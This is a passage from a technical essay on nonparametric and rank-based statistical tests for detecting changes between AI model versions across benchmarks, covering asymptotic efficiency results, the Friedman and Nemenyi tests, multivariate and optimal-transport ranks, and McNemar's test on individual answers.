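| Normal | 0.637 | 0.955 | 1 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavier tails) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| Lowest possible value | 0 | 0.864 | 1 |

*The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1956) shows that the efficiency of Wilcoxon's tests relative to the t-test is never below 108/125. The worst case is a density shaped like an upside-down parabola, and even there the rank-sum test needs only about 16% more observations than the t-test. The efficiency has no upper limit, because a few extreme scores can inflate σ² without much effect on ∫*f*². The sign test's efficiency falls to zero when the density is zero at the centre, but it is at least one third for symmetric densities with a single peak.

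Run scores on large benchmarks are usually close to normal, and Wilcoxon's test loses about 5% in efficiency on such data. It is more likely to gain power on measures such as response time.

### The Chernoff-Savage result

Herman Chernoff and Richard Savage proved in 1958 that a rank test can avoid even this small loss. The normal-score test, also called van der Waerden's test, replaces the rank *R* with Φ⁻¹(*R*/(*N* + 1)), the value a normal observation of that rank would typically have. *Exact and efficient multivariate two-sample tests through generalized linear rank statistics* (Erdmann-Pham, 2022) treats this test and Wilcoxon's as sums of weights that depend only on rank. When nothing has changed, the new version's weights are a random draw without replacement from a fixed list, so the null distribution does not depend on the scores.

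The ARE of the normal-score test against the t-test is at least 1 for every distribution with finite variance, and it equals 1 only for normal data. Paindaveine (2004), in *A Unified and Elementary Proof of Serial and Nonserial, Univariate and Multivariate* *Chernoff-Savage Results*, builds on a short argument by Joseph Gastwirth and Stephen Wolff. In one dimension it goes as follows. Let *X* have mean zero, density *f* and distribution function *F*, let *Z* = Φ⁻¹(*F*(*X*)) be the matching normal value, and let φ be the normal density. The ARE is

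σ² × ( E[ *f*(*X*)/φ(*Z*) ] )².

By Jensen's inequality, the expectation is at least 1 / E[φ(*Z*)/*f*(*X*)]. Integration by parts shows that E[φ(*Z*)/*f*(*X*)] equals E[*XZ*], which is at most σ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The ARE is therefore at least σ² × (1/σ)² = 1.

For some distributions, however, Wilcoxon's test is more efficient than the normal-score test. *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* (2013) revisits a proof that it can be up to 6/π (about 1.91) times as efficient. For the Laplace distribution, the table shows a ratio of 1.18.

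### What the efficiency results leave out

These efficiencies are limits for large samples and tiny shifts, but evaluators often have only a handful of runs and worry about large shifts. With three runs of each version, the rank-sum test has only 20 possible label assignments, so its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10 and it can never detect a shift at the 5% level. With the same runs, a t-test will almost certainly detect a drop of ten standard deviations in the new version's mean. In small samples, a two-sided signed-rank test can also be less likely to raise an alarm under some real shifts than when nothing has changed, as Amrhein shows in *An Example of a Two-Sided Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test Which Is Not Unbiased*.

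The results also assume a location shift, in which every score moves by the same amount and the shape of the distribution stays the same. An update may instead leave most of the observations alone and change a few. *Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) studies a mixture in which a small fraction of standard normal observations moves to a mean of μ and a standard deviation of *s*. Its calculation gives the signed-rank test an ARE of

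3 × [2Φ(μ/√(1 + *s*²)) − 1]² / μ².

If the affected observations move by one standard deviation and have half the usual spread, the relative efficiency of the signed-rank test is 1.19, which favours it. If they move by three standard deviations and keep the usual spread, the efficiency drops to 0.31, so the signed-rank test needs more than three times as many observations. An evaluator who is worried about rare but severe failures should therefore not rely on the 0.864 floor.

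Sign and rank tests can favor one version when the mean favors the other. If the new version gains one point in 18 of 20 pairs and loses 20 points in the other two, it is 1.1 points worse on average, but both the sign test and the signed-rank test show a significant improvement. That result may be acceptable to someone who wants to know which version usually wins, but it would mislead a customer whose costs depend on the average.

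### Benchmarks as observations

Many evaluators have only a table with one score per benchmark. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the signed-rank test for such tables. He objects to the paired t-test because a point on one data set may not be comparable to a point on another, because a few outlying data sets can dominate the average, and because small samples make it impossible to check for normality. The signed-rank test assumes that a larger difference matters more, though not in proportion to its size, and the sign test doesn't assume even that.

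Demšar's main example compares a decision-tree learner with a tuned version of itself on 14 data sets. The positive differences have a rank sum of 93 and the negative ones 12. The smaller sum is below the 5% threshold of 21, so the difference is significant. With two ties split evenly, the tuned version wins on 11 of the 14 data sets. Demšar calls this significant in a sign test as well, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. His table of critical values for that test is labeled two-tailed but contains one-sided thresholds.

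The same error matters for small suites, because five wins out of five are significant at the 5% level in the table. If all scores fall on a suite of five benchmarks, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so neither the sign test nor the signed-rank test can reach 5%, however large the losses. With six benchmarks it is 2/64, or 0.031. *StatABench* (2026) reports p = 0.016 for a comparison of two Qwen models on seven dimensions of quality. This is 2/128, the lowest value possible with seven differences, and it would have been the same if the stronger model had led by a hundredth of a point on each dimension.

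Pooling the items of all benchmarks avoids this limit. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) pools the problems of five mathematics benchmarks to get a large enough sample for signed-rank tests, and reports p = 0.055 for a 3.8% accuracy gain in its larger model. Each item is then one observation, so benchmarks with more items have more influence on the result.

With many benchmarks, Demšar's design can detect small but consistent changes. In his example, one algorithm beats another on each of a thousand data sets, but never by a significant margin. Luck could not explain all thousand wins, even though it could explain any one of them. He therefore advises against the common practice of counting only significant wins.

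Demšar compared the tests on real data by drawing ten data sets from a collection of forty, 1,000 times for each setting, and varying how strongly the draw favoured one algorithm. The signed-rank test detected a difference more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than both. As Demšar acknowledges, there was no agreed correct answer, so a higher rejection rate is only indirect evidence of power. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) treats languages as the observations and reports a smaller gap between the signed-rank and sign tests. For a small Llama model, the improvement is significant on nine of ten data sets under the signed-rank test and on eight under the sign test.

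These tests ignore measurement error within each benchmark, since Demšar requires only that the scores be reliable. They also assume the benchmarks are independent, which is doubtful when several measure similar skills.

### The Friedman test for several versions

An evaluator with *k* versions and *N* benchmarks can use the Friedman test, which Milton Friedman published in 1937. It ranks the versions from 1 to *k* on each benchmark and averages each version's ranks. If the versions are equivalent, all *k*! orders are equally likely on every benchmark, so the null distribution again follows from counting. With average ranks *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ, the statistic is

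χ²_F = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [ Σ *R*ⱼ² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4 ],

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With two versions the test reduces to a two-sided sign test. Because the chi-squared approximation is conservative, Demšar prefers a correction by Ronald Iman and James Davenport:

*F*_F = (*N* − 1)χ²_F / [*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²_F],

which he compares with an F distribution with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom. *MemCo* (2026) uses this form, with an additional correction for ties, to compare methods for coordinating AI agents.

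Demšar's example has four algorithms with average ranks of 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96 on 14 data sets. The corrected statistic is 3.69, above the 5% threshold of 2.85, so at least one algorithm differs from the others. To find out which, he uses the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least

*q* × √( *k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*) ),

where *q* depends on the number of algorithms. Here the required gap is 1.25, and the largest observed gap is 1.18, so the test cannot identify a single pair. If the evaluator decides beforehand to compare the other algorithms only with the original one, there are three comparisons instead of six and the required gap drops to 1.16. The algorithm with the best average rank then passes. Someone monitoring a deployed model can likewise compare each new version with a fixed baseline.

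The Nemenyi test is particularly weak on small suites, as *MARS* (2026) notes. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven methods on six data sets, so the average ranks of two methods, on a scale from 1 to 7, must differ by 3.68 for the test to find a significant difference.

Another flaw of average ranks is that the gap between two versions depends on which other versions are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on half of the benchmarks, with no version between them, and B beats A on the other half, with two old versions between them. B's average rank is one place better, although the two are tied head to head. Removing the old versions eliminates the gap. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends separate pairwise tests, such as the signed-rank test, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

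### Ranking each benchmark separately

With repeated runs of a whole suite, the evaluator can apply the rank-sum test to each benchmark and combine the results. Let *W*ⱼ be the new version's rank sum on benchmark *j* minus its expected value, *n*₂(*N* + 1)/2, where *N* is again the total number of runs. The combined statistic has the same form as T²:

*Q* = *W*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*W*,

where each entry of the matrix *V* is *n*₁*n*₂(*N* + 1)/12 times the rank correlation between two benchmarks in the pooled runs. Shoutir Kishore Chatterjee and Pranab Kumar Sen introduced the version for two scores in 1964, and Madan Puri and Sen gave a general account in a 1971 monograph.

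Each benchmark's rank sum has a known null distribution, but the joint distribution depends on how the scores are correlated. With four runs of each version, the chance that the new version takes the top four places on one benchmark is 1/70. The chance that it does so on two benchmarks is still 1/70 if the runs always rank in the same order on both, but 1/4,900 if the two rankings are independent, so no single table of critical values can cover both cases.

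The usual solution is to keep each run's ranks together and shuffle only the version labels. *A Comparative Power Study of the Bivariate Rank Sum Test and T2* (Bhattacharyya, Johnson and Neave, 1968) illustrates this with failure times for two components in each of eight systems, four from each of two manufacturers. The first manufacturer's centred rank sums are 7 and 0, and the rank correlation is 0.36. Of the 70 ways to assign the labels, six give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/70, or 0.086.

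The test has exact size if the runs are exchangeable, but its null distribution now depends on the observed pattern of ranks. It is therefore distribution-free only conditionally on that pattern, or approximately in large samples, where *Q* follows a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. A permuted T² also has exact size if the runs are exchangeable, so the case for using this rank test on profiles depends on its power and its resistance to outliers.

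### Why its efficiency depends on direction

T² treats all mixtures of the scores alike, but ranking does not. If the evaluator replaces two scores with their sum and difference, the ranks change and the test may give a different answer. For two normal scores with correlation ρ and shifts *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, measured in standard deviations, Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the ARE of the rank test against T² as

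(3/π) × [(1 − ρ²)/(1 − *r*²)] × [(*θ*₁² − 2*rθ*₁*θ*₂ + *θ*₂²) / (*θ*₁² − 2ρ*θ*₁*θ*₂ + *θ*₂²)],

where *r* = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) is the correlation between the ranks. With a correlation of 0.8, as in the worked example for T², *r* is 0.786. Ranking slightly weakens the correlation, so the difference between the two scores becomes noisier relative to their sum. The ARE is 0.96 when both scores rise equally and 0.89 when one rises and the other falls. Over all directions and correlations it stays between 0.87 and 0.97.

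The direction of the shift matters much more in small samples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues simulated two samples of four, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two scores and shifts that T² would detect 61% of the time. The rank test detected 74% of these shifts when both scores moved equally, but 34% when just one moved. The rank test can beat T² on normal data because T² is optimal among tests with an invariance that the rank test lacks.

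### How low the efficiency can fall

With three or more scores, the efficiency of rank and sign tests relative to Hotelling's T-squared can be arbitrarily close to zero, even for normal data. Bickel (1964) showed this for the corresponding estimates in *On Some Alternative Estimates for Shift in the P-Variate One Sample Problem*. In a 1965 paper, Bickel found that the tests share the weaknesses of the estimates.

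The formula for normal scores extends to three benchmarks and shows how this happens. Suppose the first two scores are independent and the third has a correlation of 0.70 with each, which makes it almost proportional to their sum. T² is very sensitive to a shift that breaks this relationship, because there is little noise in that direction. Ranking makes the relationship less linear and adds noise, so the ARE in the least noisy direction is only 0.28. If the correlation rises to 0.707, near its maximum of 1/√2, the ARE falls to 0.006. A profile could contain such scores if it lists a total cost next to the costs that make up most of it.

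With two scores, the efficiency of these tests relative to T² can approach zero only when the data are not normal. Bhattacharyya and Johnson (1968), in *Approach to Degeneracy and the Efficiency of Some Multivariate Tests*, found an error in Bickel's proof that the Wilcoxon version's efficiency can approach zero, and constructed a different distribution, concentrated near a line, for which it does. They also proved that the normal-score version's efficiency can be arbitrarily close to zero in some direction, so the Chernoff-Savage guarantee does not carry over to separately ranked benchmarks. E. Jacquelin Dietz later modified a sign test and a signed-rank test for pairs of scores to remove the dependence on direction.

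These extreme cases all require strong dependence between the scores. If the errors of a run are independent across benchmarks, the ranks on each benchmark are a separate random ordering, and summing the squared, standardised rank sums gives a fully distribution-free test. Its ARE against T² is a weighted average of the values for the individual benchmarks, so it cannot fall below 0.864. Errors in repeated runs may be nearly independent across benchmarks, but errors in several measures of the same reply are not.

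## The case for multivariate ranks

Ranking requires an order, and vectors have no natural order. If one run scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 70 and 65, neither ranks higher until someone decides how many coding points a mathematics point is worth. Ranking each benchmark separately avoids that decision, but the null distribution of the resulting test depends on the data, and the test's efficiency against some shifts can be close to zero.

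Multivariate ranks treat each profile as a single object. Older methods record each profile's direction from a centre and rank its distance from that centre, while newer ones match all the profiles to a fixed grid of points. For normal data and several broader families of distributions, the best tests based on these ranks are at least as efficient as Hotelling's T-squared in large samples.

### Directions from a centre

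Suppose an evaluator has *n* paired runs on *p* benchmarks, and *D*ᵢ is the vector of differences for pair *i*. Its spatial sign *U*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ/‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the unit vector in the same direction. The differences (3, 4) and (30, 40) both have the spatial sign (0.6, 0.8), so one extreme run cannot dominate the result. With a single benchmark, the spatial sign is +1 or −1.

If nothing has changed and the version labels within each pair are exchangeable, *D*ᵢ is as likely as −*D*ᵢ, and the signs tend to cancel out. The spatial sign test measures what remains:

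*Q* = (*p*/*n*) ‖*U*₁ + … + *U*ₙ‖².

When all directions are equally likely, *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. The evaluator can also get an exact p-value by randomly flipping the sign of whole difference vectors, as with T².

As in one dimension, the efficiency of this test follows from how far a small shift *θ* moves each statistic relative to its noise. We assume the distribution is spherical, meaning its density depends only on the distance *r* from the centre.

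- The mean difference moves by *θ*, and each of its components has a standard deviation of √(E[*r*²]/(*pn*)).
- The average spatial sign moves by *θ* × ((*p* − 1)/*p*) × E[1/*r*], and each of its components has a standard deviation of 1/√(*pn*). The factor (*p* − 1)/*p* appears because moving a point directly towards or away from the centre does not change its direction.

The ARE against T² is therefore

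((*p* − 1)/*p*)² × E[*r*²] × (E[1/*r*])², for *p* ≥ 2.

For normal data, this efficiency is 0.785 with two benchmarks and 0.849 with three, compared with 0.637 for the ordinary sign test on one benchmark. It approaches 1 as *p* grows, because normal vectors in many dimensions nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, so ignoring the distance loses little information. The efficiency is never below ((*p* − 1)/*p*)², since E[*r*²] × (E[1/*r*])² is at least 1.

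### Removing the dependence on units

Spatial signs, unlike T², depend on the units of measurement. A score recorded in small units has large numerical values, so it dominates the direction of nearly every difference vector.

Ronald Randles solved the problem in 1989 by replacing angles with counts. With two benchmarks, each difference vector defines a line through the origin. For any pair of vectors *i* and *j*, the evaluator counts how many of the lines through the other vectors separate them. With more benchmarks, planes or hyperplanes through the origin and *p* − 1 of the other vectors take the place of the lines. Rescaling or mixing the scores moves the points and the hyperplanes together, so the counts stay the same. After a small correction, the proportion *c*ᵢⱼ of separating hyperplanes, multiplied by π, estimates the angle the two vectors would have if the distribution were spherical.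 Randles's statistic is

(*p*/*n*) Σᵢⱼ cos(π*c*ᵢⱼ),

which has the same form as *Q*, because ‖*U*₁ + … + *U*ₙ‖² is the sum of the cosines of all the angles.

Counting hyperplanes becomes slow in many dimensions. With 50 paired runs on ten benchmarks, there are about 1.7 billion to check for each pair of vectors. A faster option is to standardise the scores first with a matrix that David Tyler proposed in 1987. The directions of the standardised vectors are then as evenly spread as those of a spherical distribution.

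### Ranking the distances as well

Hallin and Paindaveine (2002), in *Optimal Tests for Multivariate Location Based on Interdirections and Pseudo-Mahalanobis Ranks*, combine Randles's angles with the rank *R*ᵢ of each vector's distance from the centre. They measure distance after standardising, so these ranks do not depend on the units either. The Wilcoxon-type version weights each pair by its two ranks:

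[3*p*/(*n*(*n* + 1)²)] Σᵢⱼ *R*ᵢ*R*ⱼ cos(π*c*ᵢⱼ).

The normal-score version replaces each rank with the distance that a normal vector of that rank would typically have.

Their efficiency results hold for elliptical distributions, which become spherical after suitable rescaling and mixing of the scores. The normal distribution is one example and the multivariate Student *t* is another. For this class, the normal-score test has an ARE of at least 1 against T², with equality only for normal data, so the Chernoff-Savage result carries over to any number of benchmarks. The Hodges-Lehmann floor of 0.864 becomes

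(81/500) × (√(2*p* − 1) + 1)⁵ / [*p*²(√(2*p* − 1) + 5)].

This rises to 0.916 for two benchmarks, then falls towards 0.648. For a suite of 40 it is 0.69.

| Test | Distribution | 2 benchmarks | 4 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Normal | 0.785 | 0.884 | 0.951 |
| Sign | Student *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.000 | 2.250 | 2.422 |
| Sign | Lower bound, elliptical | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.810 |
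| Wilcoxon-type | Normal | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.907 |
| Wilcoxon-type | Student *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.748 | 1.533 | 1.315 |
| Wilcoxon-type | Lower bound, elliptical | 0.916 | 0.853 | 0.765 |
| Normal-score | Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal-score | Student *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.729 | 1.853 | 2.041 |
| Normal-score | Lower bound, elliptical | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Simulation results are consistent with these values. Hallin and Paindaveine generated 2,500 data sets of 200 observations on two variables for each setting. T² detected the largest shift in 91.1% of the normal data sets, the normal-score test in 90.8% and the sign test in 82.3%. With the heavy-tailed *t* distribution, the rates were 52.5% for T², 68.8% for the normal-score test and 75.6% for the sign test.

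These tests are only approximately distribution-free, in large samples. Reversing difference vectors at random makes their size exact. The evaluator needs to compute the angles and ranks only once, because a reversal changes only the signs of some cosines. A permuted T² is also exact, so the advantage of these tests is their power on heavy-tailed data.

### Matching profiles to a grid

Marc Hallin and co-authors later defined multivariate ranks using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort. Deb and colleagues use these ranks in a four-step test that compares two samples, such as *n*₁ runs of an old version and *n*₂ of a new one.

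1. Before looking at the scores, the evaluator chooses a grid of *N* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ points *h*₁, …, *h*_*N* in *p* dimensions. The points approximate a reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a cube or the standard normal.
2. The evaluator pools the *N* profiles *Z*₁, …, *Z*_*N* and assigns each to a different grid point so that the sum of squared distances Σ‖*Z*ᵢ − *h*_σ(*i*)‖² is as small as possible.
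3. The grid point assigned to a profile is its rank, *R*(*Z*ᵢ).
4. The evaluator averages the ranks of each version and computes the rank-sum statistic

[*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × ‖average rank of the old version − average rank of the new version‖².

With one benchmark and the grid 1/*N*, 2/*N*, …, 1, the optimal assignment matches scores to grid points in increasing order. This gives the ordinary ranks, and the test is Wilcoxon's two-sided rank-sum test. With more benchmarks, the assignment matches profiles on the edge of the cloud to grid points on the edge of the grid, in roughly the same direction from the center.

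A score function *J* can transform the ranks first, as normal scores do in one dimension. If Δ is the difference between the two versions' average transformed ranks, the general statistic is

[*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the transformed reference distribution. This looks like T², but Σ is known before the data arrive. For the uniform distribution on the unit cube it is 1/12 times the identity matrix, and for the standard normal it is the identity itself. Nobody has to invert an estimated covariance matrix, so the statistic exists even when there are more benchmarks than runs.

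The assignment does not use the version labels, so if the runs are exchangeable, every set of *n*₁ grid points is equally likely to belong to the old version. The evaluator can list these sets, or draw many at random, and compute the statistic for each to obtain the null distribution. Because the grid is fixed, this distribution is the same for every continuous score distribution, whatever the correlations between benchmarks. Ranking each benchmark separately does not achieve this. For large samples, the null distribution approaches chi-squared with *p* degrees of freedom. Continuity rules out tied profiles, for which the optimal assignment may not be unique.

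### An example with four runs

Suppose version A has two runs, scoring (2, 1) and (1, −2) relative to some baseline, and version B has two runs, scoring (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). The grid has four points: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The assignment with the smallest total squared distance sends each profile to the corner in its own quadrant, which is a squared distance of 1 away. Version A gets (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average (1, 0), and version B gets (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average (−1, 0). The averages differ by (2, 0), and *n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) is 1, so the statistic is 4.

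There are six ways to give version A two of the four corners. Four of them use neighbouring corners and give a statistic of 4, and the other two use opposite corners and give 0. The exact p-value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and this calculation is the same for any continuous distribution of scores. T² is undefined here because the two runs of each version differ by the same vector, (1, 3), which makes the pooled covariance matrix singular.

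Two runs per version are too few to detect a shift, but the example also shows that a symmetrical grid creates ties in the statistic. With four runs of each version and a grid of eight evenly spaced points on a circle, eight of the 70 splits share the highest value, so the p-value can't fall below 8/70, or 0.11. On an irregular grid, only a split and the same split with the versions swapped need share the highest value, so the p-value can fall to 2/70, or 0.029.

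### The signed-rank version for paired runs

For paired runs, the evaluator matches the differences *D*ᵢ to a grid and may reverse any of them first. In their review, Huang and Sen write this as choosing signs *q*ᵢ = ±1 and an assignment σ that together minimise

Σ ‖*q*ᵢ*D*ᵢ − *h*_σ(*i*)‖².

The grid must not contain two opposite points, because a difference that fits one would fit the other equally well when reversed. A difference's absolute rank is the grid point it is matched to, and its signed rank is that point multiplied by *q*ᵢ. With the grid (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, the differences (2, 1) and (−1, 3) fit best if the second is reversed and matched to (1, −1). Their signed ranks are then (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

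The test statistic is *W*ᵀΣ⁻¹*W*, where *W* is the sum of the signed ranks divided by √*n*, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference distribution after random sign reversals. If the labels within each pair are exchangeable, the signs behave like *n* independent tosses of a fair coin. The null distribution then depends only on the grid, and for large *n* it approaches chi-squared with *p* degrees of freedom. With five pairs, the p-value still cannot fall below 2/32.

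The test can also show how large a shift is. *Multivariate Symmetry* (2023), which introduced the signed-rank version, notes that it yields distribution-free confidence sets for the centre. To build one, the evaluator subtracts each candidate shift from every difference, repeats the test, and keeps the candidates that the test does not reject. For a model update, the set is a region of jointly plausible changes across all benchmarks, and its coverage does not depend on normality.

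### How efficient the transport tests are

For normal data, a normal grid makes the rank-sum test as efficient as T² against every small shift. In large samples, the map that assigns normal data with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *C* to a standard normal grid approaches *C*^(−1/2)(*x* − *μ*). T² standardises the data in the same way, so the two statistics nearly coincide. In the example with three nearly dependent normal scores, the normal grid has an efficiency of 1, compared with only 0.006 for separate ranking.

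Deb and colleagues prove lower bounds for several families of continuous distributions, under mild smoothness conditions:

- If the benchmarks are independent, the ARE is at least 0.864 with a uniform distribution on the cube and at least 1 with a normal reference.
- For elliptical distributions, it is at least 1 with a normal reference. With the "spherical uniform" distribution, which combines a random direction with a uniform distance between 0 and 1, the floor is the one Hallin and Paindaveine found, so it falls from 0.916 for two benchmarks towards 0.648.
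- If some rotation of the scores makes them independent, the ARE is at least 1 with a normal reference.

The normal reference has the better guarantee in every case because the standard normal is the only spherical distribution with independent components. The bounds do not require finite variance, and the efficiency can be arbitrarily high for heavy-tailed scores. The test can also be used without knowing which family the data come from, whereas the theory of the older rank tests assumes elliptical data. Huang and Sen also report bounds of 0.864 and 1 for the signed-rank test with independent components.

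No lower bound on efficiency is known for location shifts in general. The theorems do not rule out poor efficiency on benchmark data, because several measures of the same reply are neither independent nor likely to be elliptical. Cost and response time, for example, are both skewed and tend to rise together.

The bounds also hold only in the limit of large samples. With few runs, the assignment mostly follows the directions in which the scores vary most, so it may not distinguish runs well along a combination of scores that varies very little. T² is strongest at detecting shifts in such combinations, provided there are enough runs to estimate the covariance matrix.

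### Simulations against T-squared

Deb and colleagues first checked whether the efficiencies hold in samples of realistic size. They drew two independent variables from the density for which the uniform grid is least efficient, shifted both by 0.1, and used between 100 and 1,100 observations per group. The uniform-grid test had about the same power as T² did with 86.4% as many observations, as the theory predicts.

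They then compared power at 300 observations per group, with two or four variables and 500 simulated data sets per setting.

| Distribution | 2 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal grid equals T², uniform grid slightly worse | T² slightly ahead of both grids |
| Independent Laplace | Uniform grid best, then normal grid, then T² | Same order |
| Correlated elliptical | Both grids ahead of T² | Normal grid marginally ahead of T², uniform grid about equal |
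| Log-normal | Both grids far ahead of T² | Both grids far ahead of T² |

The paper swaps the names Laplace and logistic between its list of settings and its discussion. The efficiency of 1.5 that it quotes for the independent case is the value for the Laplace distribution.

These results support the rank tests on skewed and heavy-tailed data, but 300 runs per version is far more than most evaluators can do. Even Xu and Wu's 50 runs per model are unusual. The simulations also shift every variable by the same amount, while evaluators often worry that an update will improve one skill and worsen another.

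### Changes other than a shift in the mean

The rank-sum test can also detect changes that don't affect the mean. In another simulation by Deb and colleagues, with three variables and 200 observations per group, both groups had mean zero but differed in spread and shape. T² had essentially no power, while the rank tests detected the largest changes nearly every time. An evaluator who cares only about average performance would consider these detections false alarms.

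Some changes leave the average ranks equal, and the rank-sum test has almost no power against them. One example is an update that makes scores more erratic in a symmetrical way around the same centre. Kernel tests can detect these changes. A kernel *K* measures the similarity of two points, for instance as exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²). Deb and colleagues apply it to the ranks and compute

[*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × (average *K* within the old version + average *K* within the new version − 2 × average *K* between versions).

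The statistic is large when runs of the same version have more similar ranks than runs of different versions. Its null distribution again depends only on the grid, the kernel and the sample sizes. With a suitable kernel, its power to detect any fixed difference between two continuous distributions approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. With a distance-based kernel and only one benchmark, the test is the Cramér-von Mises test, a classical comparison of two distributions.

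In simulations with three variables, 200 observations per group and changes only in the correlations, the rank versions had more power than the usual kernel and energy tests on the raw data. They kept their power on log-normal data, while the energy test lost some. With 75 variables, the results were mixed. When correlations faded with the distance between variables and the correlation between neighbours changed from 0.3 to 0.7, the energy test detected about 40% of the changes and the normal-grid rank tests about 70%. When all pairs of variables had the same correlation and it rose above 0.5, the ordinary kernel test clearly outperformed the rank versions.

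Even a test with power against every fixed change has meaningful power against small changes in only a limited number of directions, as Erdmann-Pham points out. An evaluator who suspects a particular kind of change can therefore do better by choosing a score function for it. The test is as efficient as a likelihood-ratio test, the standard parametric method, when the score function matches the real change. A wrong choice reduces the test's power but does not affect its size. The same approach can combine scores for location and spread in one test without a correction for multiple testing, or make the test insensitive to a nuisance change, such as the rotation of a sample in a microscope image.

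### Choosing the grid and the units

Two evaluators with the same data can get different p-values if they use different grids. The grid may be a random sample from the reference distribution or a regular pattern. Hallin's construction places the points on concentric spheres. The sphere a profile is assigned to gives its rank, and its position on that sphere gives its sign. For 40 runs on two benchmarks, the grid could be five circles of eight points each. Any of these grids keeps the test's size exact, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. Trying several grids and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate.

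The transport tests also lack the full invariance of T² and of Hallin and Paindaveine's tests. With a spherical reference distribution, rotating all the profiles rotates their ranks, provided that the grid rotates too. But rescaling a single benchmark can change the assignment. Suppose the old version scores (4, 4) and (1, 2), the new one scores (3, 3) and (2, 1), and the grid again consists of the four corners. The statistic is 4 if the first benchmark's scores are multiplied by ten, and 0 if the second benchmark's scores are multiplied by ten instead.

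Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation over the pooled runs removes the effect of units. The evaluator can also standardise with the full covariance matrix of the pooled runs, which removes the effect of mixing the scores, apart from a rotation. Neither step affects the test's exact size, because the pooled runs do not depend on the version labels. But the second step requires an invertible covariance matrix, so the evaluator again needs more runs than benchmarks.

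Computing time is rarely a problem for repeated runs. Standard algorithms solve the assignment in a number of steps proportional to *N*³ at worst, which is about a million for 100 runs. The evaluator solves it once and then only reshuffles the grid points to get the p-value. If the observations are 20,000 items instead, *N*³ is eight trillion and an exact solution may be impractical, but faster approximate algorithms exist.

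### Use on benchmark profiles

It is unclear whether anyone has applied these tests to AI benchmark profiles. Huang and Sen introduce their review with a list of uses that includes regression, time series and tests of independence, but not AI evaluation. The evidence for extra power therefore comes from theory and from simulated data that do not imitate benchmark scores.

The likely gain from multivariate ranks depends on the design. Scores from repeated runs of a large suite are close to normal, so a rank test using a normal grid would match T² in large samples but improve on it little. If the errors are also independent across benchmarks, a test that ranks each benchmark separately is already distribution-free.

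Multivariate ranks are more promising when each item has several measures. An evaluator might compare the response time, cost and length of each reply, which are correlated and often heavy-tailed. The signed-rank version could then have considerably more power than a permuted T², with the same exact size under exchangeability. Adding correctness to the vector is harder, because the difference in correctness on a single answer can only be −1, 0 or +1, which violates the continuity assumption.

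## The case for testing individual answers

Most of the tests so far use scores averaged over many questions. Advocates of testing individual answers object that averaging discards the pairing between versions, because it no longer shows which questions each version got right. Two versions that each score 50% on the same 1,000 questions would have identical profiles whether they got the same 500 questions right or opposite halves.

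When a model changes only slightly, most of the information about the change comes from pairing the two versions' answers to each item. Suppose both versions score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the *N* items, a rate Kübler and colleagues describe as usual for models modified to run more cheaply. The difference between the scores has a variance of 0.5/*N* if the evaluator treats them as independent, but 0.1/*N* if the evaluator pairs the answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop with a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator needs about 31,000 items without pairing and 6,200 with it.

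Some researchers skip the scoring and compare the text of the answers, or the probabilities from which the model draws each word.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the old version answers *L* items correctly that the new version misses (losses), and the new version answers *G* items correctly that the old one missed (gains). The change in accuracy is (*G* − *L*)/*N*, so items on which the versions agree do not affect it. If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Quinn McNemar used this fact in 1947 to compare two proportions from the same sample. The statistic

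(*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided form. They compare *L* with the number of heads in *L* + *G* tosses of a fair coin. Because they want to detect degradation, they count only an excess of losses as evidence. This is the sign test, with items as observations. For example, one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, lost 17 items on the science benchmark GPQA and gained 4. The probability of getting at least 17 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0036.

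If each version answers every item several times, the evaluator again averages the repeats. These averages can fall between 0 and 1, so Kübler and colleagues replace the coin-toss calculation with a permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the item differences.

They use the same permutation test for benchmarks with graded scores. On TruthfulQA, where they measured how closely each answer matched a correct one, it gives a p-value of 0.00001 for a version of Llama with 4-bit weights. A sign test, which counts only which version scored higher on each item, gives 0.023.

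### Three ways to combine benchmarks

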